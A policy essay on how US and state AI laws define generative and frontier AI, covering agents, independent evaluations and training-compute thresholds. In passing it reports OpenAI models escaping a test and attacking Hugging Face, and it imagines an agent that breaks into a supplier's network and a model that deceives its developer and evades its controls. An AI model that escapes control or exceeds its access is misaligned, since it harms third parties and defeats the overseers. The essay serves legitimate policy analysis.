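After ChatGPT appeared, some legislators outside the European Union wrote laws about generative AI rather than general-purpose AI. China issued interim measures on generative AI services in 2023. In the United States, LexisNexis' *ChatGPT Draws State Lawmakers Attention to AI* counted AI bills or resolutions in at least 28 states early that year, though most of them only set up task forces, commissions or agencies.

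Regulating AI systems according to whether they generate content works well for some harms. If a fake video ruins somebody's reputation, a system's output did the damage, so a law about systems that produce video targets the cause. But whether a system can also produce essays or images hardly matters if it breaks into a power company's network.

Some legislators who said "generative" seem to have meant "general". In *Opening Statement*, Senator Hickenlooper (2023) introduced a hearing on AI transparency by contrasting "Narrow-AI", such as Alexa and Siri, with ChatGPT and "new Generative AI-systems", which could plan a trip, create artwork or remix a song. But the opposite of narrow is general, and ChatGPT differed in his examples by the number of unrelated things it could do. Siri also generates output, since it speaks its answers aloud. Nothing ties the remark to a bill, but a drafter who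 used the word his way would write a law about systems that produce content when they meant systems that can do many different things.

### The bill that ChatGPT helped to write

Barry Finegold, a Democratic state senator in Massachusetts, filed one of the earliest bills of this kind on 20 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. His spokesperson told Li, in *State Senator drafts legislation to regulate tools like ChatGPT*, that Finegold had used the chatbot as a co-author to "illustrate its power". In the last section of the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023), the human authors accept the blame for any errors.

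The bill was meant to protect the public's safety, privacy and intellectual property rights. It applied to machine learning models with at least a billion parameters and counted them as generative if they produced "text or other forms of output", with ChatGPT as its example.

The phrase "other forms of output" removes the limit that the word "generative" would set, because every machine learning model has an output. A credit-scoring model produces a score, and a facial-recognition model produces a name. Read literally, the definition covers any model with enough parameters.

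The bill's threshold of one billion parameters fits the harms it names poorly. To prevent plagiarism, the bill required companies to watermark all text or offer a way to check whether a model had written it. But smaller models can also write school essays. One of the widely used language models that the European Commission later listed in its guidelines has 600 million parameters, so Finegold's bill would not have covered it. A system that picks adverts for a social network, however, can have far more than a billion parameters. Its operator would have had to register with the attorney general and comply with the watermarking rule, even though the system doesn't write text.

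The bill's privacy duties would have required companies to get informed consent from individuals before collecting, using or disclosing their data. A hospital could do this, but a developer training a model on a large part of the public internet could not, because it would have to find everyone who had posted a comment there. The bill's purpose mentioned intellectual property, but none of its operating standards dealt with training on copyrighted work. The closest provision was a duty to describe the training data when registering.

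ChatGPT clearly influenced this bill, which names it in the title, the purpose and the definition, but that doesn't mean the bill resulted from a misdescription of AI capabilities. Finegold, quoted by Governing, said that such programs could "do amazing things" and that he wanted guardrails to protect the consumer, which is a fair enough description. His mistake was to generalise from one product. ChatGPT is large, writes text and raises privacy questions, and the bill treated these traits as if they always came together.

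### Deepfakes and Section 230

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal aimed their No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in June 2023, at a narrower harm. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), Hawley's office gives deepfakes as the example, warning that people could suffer "life-destroying consequences" for things they never said or did. The Senate bill, *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides.

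The word "generative" fits deepfakes, because a deepfake is generated media and the definition lists the media it covers. The definition also rightly has no threshold for model size, since a small model can make a convincing fake.

The problem is the clause that uses the definition. It would remove an online service's immunity if the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. If someone makes a fake video of a former girlfriend on his own computer and uploads it to a social network, the network has not used or provided the software. It could still claim immunity for hosting the video, even though the hosting causes much of the harm.

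If a user posts a libel and the network's software automatically translates it into Spanish, a legal claim over the post arguably involves the network's use of generative AI. The network could then become liable for words that a person wrote. A coalition letter signed by the R Street Institute (2023) that December criticized this sort of breadth, calling the bill "sweeping" and saying it threatened free expression and content moderation.

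The letter's point about moderation needs a qualification, because the bill left in place subsection (c)(2)(A) of Section 230, which protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith. This also makes Hawley's own speech for the bill rather odd. When he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on 13 December 2023, he complained that the big technology companies "censor the living daylights out of anybody they don't like", according to his office's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). Yet removing posts was the one thing for which his bill expressly kept their protection. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, as the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) reported, and one objection was enough to stop the bill.

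Even for deception, a law about generative AI covers only part of the problem. Chesterman (2025), in *Lawful but Awful*, counted 45 national laws against false information online in 2016 and 151 in 2023. ChatGPT was available for only about the last year of that period, so most governments were responding to something else, such as election manipulation or false claims about Covid-19. The demand for lies existed before generative AI made them easier to produce.

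Chesterman also distinguishes disinformation, which is false and malicious, from "mal-information", which can be true and still do harm, such as an intimate photograph that an ex-partner publishes without consent. If the photograph is genuine, no definition of generative AI will cover it, though the victim may be no better off than the victim of a deepfake.

A drafter can avoid some of this by writing deception into the rule. In September 2023, Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill with Hawley and two other senators to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. She told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill targeted fraudulent impersonations of candidates, and noted that the constitution protects satire. Protection for satire is easy to forget. Chesterman recalls that Singapore's Media Literacy Council once listed satire as a kind of fake news and had to apologise.

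### One licence for GPT-4 and facial recognition

Blumenthal and Hawley published a broader plan in the same month. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces it. Its first item is a licensing regime, under an independent oversight body, that would cover companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models "used in high-risk situations", such as facial recognition.

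The word "or" in the licensing clause separates the two technologies, so the clause does not confuse them. Under the framework, GPT-4 needed a licence because of its breadth, and facial recognition needed one because of its use. The framework also uses "generative" with some care. The word appears in the discussion of sexual images of children and products for children, but not in the licensing clause.

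Both kinds of developer would have to meet the same conditions on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, but testers should look for quite different things in the two cases. For GPT-4, they should mostly look for what the model can do, including things its developer never intended. For facial recognition, the ability is obvious, and people worry about errors and about who is watching whom. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the committee that a system that works equally well for everyone may only be a more effective tool for the powerful to "dominate, manipulate, and discriminate". A very accurate face scanner would pass its tests, and its accuracy would make it more useful for surveillance. Hartzog wanted to ban biometric surveillance in public places, which a licence doesn't do.

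The clause also put the duty on the developer while defining one category by how customers use the software. A company that sold the same matching software to a photo album app and a police force would need a licence because of the police sale, even if it had not known about that sale when it built the model.

At the hearing on the framework that September, Blumenthal said he wanted to prevent harms through "a licensing regime focused on risk". In News 12's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023), he said he had seen how "impersonations and fraudulent photographs" could mislead people. But the voice-cloning program behind his demonstration in May might well have needed no licence, because it was neither a sophisticated general-purpose model nor, on the face of it, a system used in high-risk situations. Other items in the framework addressed impersonation by requiring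 watermarks or similar disclosures on deepfakes and by letting victims sue. Licensing got the attention, though, and WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) put it in the headline and left facial recognition for the second paragraph.

At the September hearing, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported both parts of the licensing clause and compared the licence to a driving licence. He did not think one agency could do everything, and said the approval of new drugs, for example, should stay where it was. He also asked for a "safety break" on any AI system that controls critical infrastructure, like a household circuit breaker. The framework also uses the term "safety brakes", but to mean telling people when AI makes decisions about them and giving them a human review. A loan applicant needs those protections, but they would not stop a program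 that was switching off the power grid.

### An agent that publishes nothing

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions, not only by answering questions. A logistics company might use one to look after its servers. The agent would read error logs, type commands and change settings, and no customer would see anything it wrote. While trying to fix a fault, it might guess a password and break into a supplier's network.

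William Dally of NVIDIA told senators in 2023 that an AI program takes an input and produces an output, and that it can't cause harm if nobody connects the output to anything harmful. An agent is a program whose output somebody has connected to something that can do harm. Agents caused harm in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face.

Most definitions of generative AI cover the logistics agent only because its commands happen to be text. If its model instead looked at a screen and produced only mouse clicks, the agent would be just as dangerous, but it would probably fall outside these definitions because mouse clicks aren't normally considered "media".

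| Text | Agent that types commands | Agent that only clicks | Do the duties bear on a break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finegold's bill, 2023 | Covered above a billion parameters | Covered above a billion parameters | Slightly, through risk assessments |
| Section 230 bill, 2023 | Covered | Probably not covered | No |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Covered if the model is "sophisticated" and general-purpose | Covered on the same condition | Yes, through testing and incident reports |
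| Massachusetts Senate text, 2026 | Covered if the model is above 10^26 operations | Covered on the same condition | Yes, through outside evaluation |

Finegold's first bill covered clicks through its loose phrase "other forms of output", but most of its duties are useless here. A watermark on the agent's commands would show the supplier that a machine had typed them, though the supplier would have more serious problems. Text watermarks also tend to work by slightly changing which words a model chooses, and a computer command has to be exact. The only relevant requirement was that companies regularly assess "reasonably foreseeable risks", and the bill did not explain what to look for.

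The Section 230 bill covers the typing agent but does not affect the supplier's complaint. That complaint is about a break-in, not anything a user posted, so the logistics company had no Section 230 immunity for the bill to remove.

The framework works well because it relies on general purpose rather than generation. The European Commission's test for general-purpose models also covers the typing agent through its underlying model, although that test depends partly on generation.

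So the bigger gap is usually in the duties attached to generative AI, not in its definition. Labels, watermarks and disclosure are meant to protect a reader or viewer whom the system might fool, and the agent has none. If a legislature added agents to its definition, the law would still do nothing about the break-in. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has separate categories for generative AI, high-impact AI and systems above a compute threshold, so it can at least attach different duties to each.

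### How Finegold's target changed

Finegold had moved away from generative AI by 17 January 2025, when he filed the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025). The Legislature's summary of the bill describes guardrails for frontier models. The break-ins of 2026 can't explain the change, because they happened about a year and a half later.

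In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate's budget committee put a chapter on frontier AI into a large economic development bill, *Senate No. 3178*. The bill defines an AI model as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Both versions of the agent fit this definition. It still uses the word "generate", but it depends on the effect of the output, not on whether the output is a picture or a paragraph.

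The chapter also describes the harm it covers, which the 2023 bill did only with the word "safety". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The last two describe agents fairly well.

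Senator Rush added the best-known part of the proposal, the duty of independent evaluation, to the committee's text by an amendment, printed as Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). The Senate passed the bill a day later, on 24 July. Rush's colleague Finegold has defended the idea in public and, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, sponsored the AI provisions.

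The text that the Massachusetts Legislature published would require developers with revenues above $500 million to have outsiders evaluate their frontier models at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk, examine how far the models could automate AI research, and state whether they disagreed with the developer's own risk report. They would have access to the developer's most capable models. The developer would normally pay them, but the payment could not depend on the result.

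Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, contrasts this with the annual audit that Illinois requires, which mainly checks whether a company follows its own rules. Donnie Fowler of OpenAI compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart. For the logistics agent, the Massachusetts evaluation is the relevant one, because a company could follow its own safety guidelines and still release a model that breaks into networks if the guidelines didn't cover hacking.

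OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. The text offers limited support for this. The evaluation section doesn't require companies to wait for the evaluator's report before releasing a model, although a review every four months would take staff time and might make a company cautious. Google also opposes the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

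Anthropic supports the bill and describes it somewhat generously. Moberg (2026), in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, reports on an event the company sponsored, where Brian Peters, its head of North American government affairs, said that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework". He added that the government needs the power to step in when an evaluator finds a problem. But Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development, so a developer could keep working on a model after the public learned it was dangerous.

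When Finegold changed his target, he dropped some of his earlier concerns. The 2026 chapter doesn't address watermarks, consent or plagiarism. Cloning a grandson's voice to steal $5,000 falls far below its threshold, and the cloning software is almost certainly below 10^26 operations. These omissions are reasonable in a law about catastrophes, but they mean that the new proposal doesn't replace the old one. Rush's amendment goes a small way toward covering lesser harms, such as ordinary personal injury, by asking the attorney general to explore licensing evaluators for them.

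Hawley and Blumenthal moved in the same direction with their 2025 bill, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes as aimed at the most powerful developers. Facial recognition, one of the two kinds of AI named in their 2023 licensing clause, would be very unlikely to reach the new bill's compute threshold.

The Massachusetts chapter is not law. Six negotiators from the two chambers, including Finegold, have had the bill since 30 July, and the version the House passed has no provisions on frontier AI. The bill dies with the session unless they agree on a text and both chambers pass it by 5 January 2027. The odds may not be good, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals have tended to fail, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law.

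## Why do frontier AI laws use training compute, and does it track capability?

The Massachusetts proposal, California's SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 each cover a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. Their sponsors worry about weapons, hacking and loss of control, and they use training compute as a proxy for the capabilities that create those risks. The proxy works only as long as the models trained with the most compute are also the most capable.

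That assumption was reasonable in 2023, when federal officials first wrote 10^26 into a rule, but it now looks much weaker. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

### How a compute threshold works

A developer can count training operations from the model or from the hardware. The European Commission's formula for the first method is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the time they spent on training. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed in practice, 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 100 days on 29,000 chips.

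Developers plan a training run on 29,000 chips well ahead, so they know before it starts whether the model will pass the compute threshold. They can't test its capabilities that early, because they find out what a model can do only after training it. An inspector could also, in principle, check the compute total against a data centre's records. CSIS notes that California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have put some obligations on providers of computing power as well as on developers.

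SB 53 makes these advantages criteria for updating its definition of a frontier model. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

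Evidence also linked training compute to capability. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capability, because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks.

The counting rules leave developers some choice. A chip can multiply numbers stored in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8 bits, and it performs more operations per second on the shorter numbers. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a precision. In a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov puts the gain from shorter numbers at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips, compared with about two on older ones. Two developers who ran the same Rubin chips for three months could therefore report totals more than four times apart.

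### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the figure by requiring developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Michelle Lopes Maldonado points out in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had reached 10^26 at the time. In February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order, xAI's Grok 3 became the first to pass it.

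Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold. She is right that no experiment has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 but not at half that. The order's drafters seem to have picked a round figure just above the training compute of the models then in use, so that reporting would begin with the next generation. Most later American drafters kept the figure and changed the tests that accompany it.

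| Text | Compute threshold | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Developer can rebut the presumption | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million; separate rule for distilled models | Replaced March 2026 |
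| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | California's language | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | Enacted |
| Michigan HB 4668 | None | $100 million spent in a year and $5 million on one model | Proposed |
| Great American AI Act (US House) | 10^26 | Same as California | Discussion draft |
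| Anthropic's draft federal bill, 2026 | 10^25 | Separate standard for blocking a model | Draft under revision |

The three state laws copied the 2023 order's general compute threshold but not its lower threshold for biology models. The order included the lower one because a model can be dangerous in one field with a thousandth of the training compute. A biology model trained with 10^24 operations would have fallen under the order, but none of the state laws covers it. Even a much larger one might escape SB 53, which applies only to foundation models.

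Developers can also get around the threshold by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it reproduces much of the larger model's behaviour with far less compute. A developer might spend 10^27 operations on the large model and 10^25 on the small one, then sell only the small one. The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. According to Maldonado, the March 2026 amendments replaced that rule and the $100 million cost test with California's wording.

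California's wording probably doesn't cover a small model distilled from a larger one. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but a distilled model is usually a new model, so its count starts from zero. New York's law became more consistent with California's but lost its provision for distillation.

Under a cost test, a model can fall outside a law as computing gets cheaper, without becoming any less capable. A run of 10^26 operations will eventually cost less than $100 million, and the resulting model would then have fallen outside SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act. A revenue test avoids this problem. The California Assembly committee that added one to SB 53, to spare smaller startups, set it at $100 million, and the enacted law sets it at $500 million.

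### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was responding to an OpenAI proposal to pace AI development by how well models predict text, but his remarks on compute matter more for existing laws. Kaplan (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

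A training compute total can leave out a lot if it counts only the first stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further, for example by rewarding good answers, and this second stage has become much larger. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified on X that its figure includes the second stage. SB 53's threshold also includes it, so Kaplan's total and the threshold measure roughly the same thing.

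Kaplan's "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 as well, while several earlier Opus models used less. He bases his estimates on prices and chip speeds, and one of his revisions illustrates Kaplan's complaint about public estimates. He had thought the Opus 4 models took the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips, and he has now halved that figure.

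If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, training compute ranks Anthropic's models fairly well, since the largest are also the best. It works less well for comparing companies that use different methods, or models released years apart. A legal threshold depends on both comparisons, because the same number applies to every developer until someone changes it.

The disclosure also weakens a common argument for using compute, that outsiders can verify it. Researchers who had studied Anthropic's models closely still overestimated the models' training compute, and the public got a more accurate answer when the company published one. An inspector with access to the company's records would be more accurate than those researchers, but SB 53 doesn't provide for one.

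None of this makes the California Assembly committee's 2025 description of frontier developers a misdescription, since its analysts had no better estimates. It is plausible but not certain that the description influenced the figure of 10^26, because the 2023 order already contained that number.

### Which duties would lapse?

Under SB 53, a company's size alone does not create any duties. The revenue test applies only to frontier developers, and a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of", a frontier model. A company with revenue of $2 billion whose best model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train therefore has no duties under the act.

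A company that has crossed the threshold once remains a frontier developer, but most of its duties concern its frontier models, not its other products.

| SB 53 duty | Who owes it | Company with one model above 10^26 and others below | Company with no model above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Applies, but only has to address the model above | Does not apply |
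| Publish a transparency report at release | All frontier developers | Applies to the model above | Does not apply |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Applies to incidents with the model above | Does not apply |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Applies | Does not apply |

Suppose a company trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations for internal research and sells another trained with 6 × 10^25. Under SB 53, the internal model makes the company a frontier developer, but the company owes no transparency report on the model it sells. It also would not have to tell the state if that model deceived the company and evaded its controls, because AGORA's text of the law defines critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models.

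Anthropic would probably still be bound by the act as a company. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic already has frontier models. It has also postponed a new training run until January 2027. Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, and the act applies from the start of training. Anthropic may well keep publishing safety reports for all its models as a matter of policy, but it would be free to stop for those under the threshold.

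The same applies in New York and Illinois, which use California's definition. The Massachusetts text would give outside evaluators access to a developer's most capable models, but would require them to assess catastrophic risks only for frontier models. An evaluator could spend four months on an older, larger model while a newer and better one went unreviewed.

After its models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Stronger duties would help with models above the law's training-compute threshold, but the law would still impose no duties for a model just below it.

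European law is less exposed, partly because its threshold is ten times lower. Most Claude models under 10^26 are probably still above 10^25, though backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less" than 10^26. More importantly, crossing 10^25 creates only a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. Its developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities.

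### What a sixfold gain does to a fixed number

Old and new models are hard to compare because benchmarks become too easy within a few years and researchers then stop using them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a statistical scale that rates models and benchmarks together, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met. They assumed nothing about how ability grows with compute, so they could use the scale to estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year.

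Genewein and colleagues' more cautious figure was threefold. Suppose that reaching some ability takes exactly 10^26 operations today. The compute needed for the same ability then falls as follows:

| Years later | If efficiency triples each year | If efficiency improves sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

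If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold each year, a model that SB 53 only just covers today could have an equally capable successor next year trained with a sixth of the threshold compute. After three years, 10^26 operations would be enough to train a model as capable as one that now takes more than 2 × 10^28.

The compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold in about 15 months at the table's sixfold rate and 25 months at its threefold rate. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26 today, a model equivalent to one at the old threshold could fall below the new one by early 2028, or by early 2029 at the slower rate.

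Both rates are averages over many models and may change. The estimate by Ho and colleagues also relies on training compute figures, which are often outside estimates. If those figures were too high mainly for the newest models, the true improvement was more than sixfold.

Models also use compute after training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and the developer can often get better results by letting it work longer or try several times. Maldonado points out that much of the cost then comes from answering queries. The same model may fail a hacking task with one attempt but succeed with a hundred, and a training compute threshold doesn't capture this difference because the training total is the same.

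### How many models will cross the threshold?

Some capable models are trained with less than 10^26 operations, but many more are passing that threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many models would pass it, based on trends in spending, chip prices and the number of notable models published each year.

| Notable models above 10^26 operations | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
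| By 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median projection assumes that the compute of the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year and that the largest computing cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. The conservative projection assumes that investment in a single cluster levels off at $30 billion, and the aggressive one assumes that a cluster costs about $1 trillion.

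The numbers could be too low or too high. Epoch AI counts only publicly known models that meet its notability test, and it counts a model and its later refinements as one. A regulator who treated each refined version as a separate frontier model would have a longer list. But the projection starts from estimates of training compute, and Kaplan's disclosure means that a list based on such estimates probably included too many Claude models.

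Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, similarly forecast that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. They found that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

Whether covering 235 models would be overreach depends on the law's purpose. Maldonado writes that a definition meant for a handful of systems is about to cover a couple of hundred. If the purpose is to watch for abilities nobody has seen before, she is right, and only the leading models matter. At Epoch AI's growth rate, the largest training run five years after Grok 3 would use about 2,000 times as much compute as a threshold of 10^26 operations.

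If the purpose is to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, the law would be right to cover all 235 models, provided that they had the dangerous ability. Compute can't show whether they do. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 should be far better than Grok 3, and its help would be just as dangerous if larger models existed. SB 53 serves both purposes. It tells the technology department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", but the duties it imposes concern deaths and damage in absolute terms.

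### The $5.6 million model

The best-known claim about the resources needed to train AI was also an underestimate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best one OpenAI was selling, and news reports put its cost at about $5.6 million. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on an earlier model, V3, published the month before. The final training run used 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at the report's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report expressly excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, chip purchases, and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

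Reporters often compared DeepSeek's figure with the $100 million or more that Sam Altman had said GPT-4 cost, though the two figures covered different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a better comparison that month, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek had been efficient, but its model cost several times less to train, rather than the twenty times less that the GPT-4 comparison implied.

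DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was accurate for what it covered, but people misdescribed it as the total cost of a rival to the leading American models, which the technical report already contradicted. The broader lesson people took from the episode, that strong models needed less computing than the public thought, has held up better, and Kaplan has now confirmed it for Claude.

V3 used little training compute. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 53 and a third of the European one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, used DeepSeek that October as its example of what SB 53 would miss. It cited US government tests in which DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than similar American ones. Being easy to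 hijack makes a model's capabilities easier to misuse, but it doesn't mean the model can cause a catastrophe.

Two bills in Congress followed within two weeks. On 29 January Senator Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology from China, exports of it to China, and American investment in Chinese AI. Read literally, the import ban could apply to someone who downloaded DeepSeek's free model to a laptop. The cost reports plausibly influenced the bill, since Hawley proposed it the week cheap Chinese AI was the main news, but a strong Chinese model would have alarmed him whatever it cost.

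The second bill, by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, would have banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. They were concerned that the Chinese government could obtain users' data. That concern would have applied equally if the model had cost $5 billion, so it does not establish that the cost claim influenced the bill.

New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, some weeks after OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek plausibly prompted the bill's rule for distilled models, which fits that accusation and later had a floor of $5 million in compute cost. The floor could just as well be a round number meant to spare universities, so a link to the $5.6 million reported for training DeepSeek-V3 has not been shown.

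The episode also shows how a misreported cost can mislead people about which companies a cost-based law would cover. Michigan's HB 4668, as described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, has no compute threshold and instead covers companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. A reader of the January headlines would conclude that DeepSeek met the second condition but fell far short of the first. Counting its spending on research and hardware, the company might well have met both.

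### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill, written by Anthropic, that treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on X on 17 October. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

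Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei publicly called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that the proposed 10²⁵ threshold was about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models, and that compliance costs could favor the best-funded laboratories over smaller developers.

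Four days later Kaplan published his figures. Most of that year's Claude models had used more compute than the proposed threshold, but less than ten times as much. Sacks's comparison may still hold for the largest models of some companies. He was also repeating the public estimates of the time, so at worst he made an honest mistake. But Anthropic knew its own totals when it wrote the draft. A federal law with the usual threshold of 10^26 would have excluded most of the models the company released in 2026, which may be why it asked for a lower one.

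His point about startups is partly right. At DeepSeek's price, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million, and one of 10^26 about $170 million. Many startups could raise $17 million, and the price is falling. A company with a few dozen staff and no revenue could therefore exceed 10^25 operations.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most AI startups build products on other companies' models and never train a large one. The upper end of Kumar and Manning's forecast is 306 models above 10^25 worldwide by the end of 2028, and a few large companies will produce many of them. A compute threshold also doesn't have to determine which companies bear the heaviest costs. SB 53 uses a revenue test for that, which would exempt Sacks's startup from the framework and other costly duties at either threshold.

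Advocates of stricter regulation attacked the same draft for a different reason. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would allow a model to be stopped only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they believed the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

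The two complaints are compatible. Sacks thought the bill would cover too many models, and the advocates thought the government could act against too few of the models it covered. A bill could cover every model trained with more than 10^25 operations and still do little about a dangerous one, or it could cover only ten models and make each of them very hard to release.

### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

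Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, had already answered much of the criticism of compute. They think a threshold should pick out models that may be risky and deserve a closer look, but they don't claim that compute measures risk. Developers of those models should first have to notify the government. Tests and risk assessments should follow, and the results should determine what precautions the developers have to take. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes.

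This is a good defence against the complaint that compute is a crude measure. A filter only has to be easy to apply and miss few of the models that matter. If it picks out a harmless model, the only consequences are some paperwork and a test that finds nothing.

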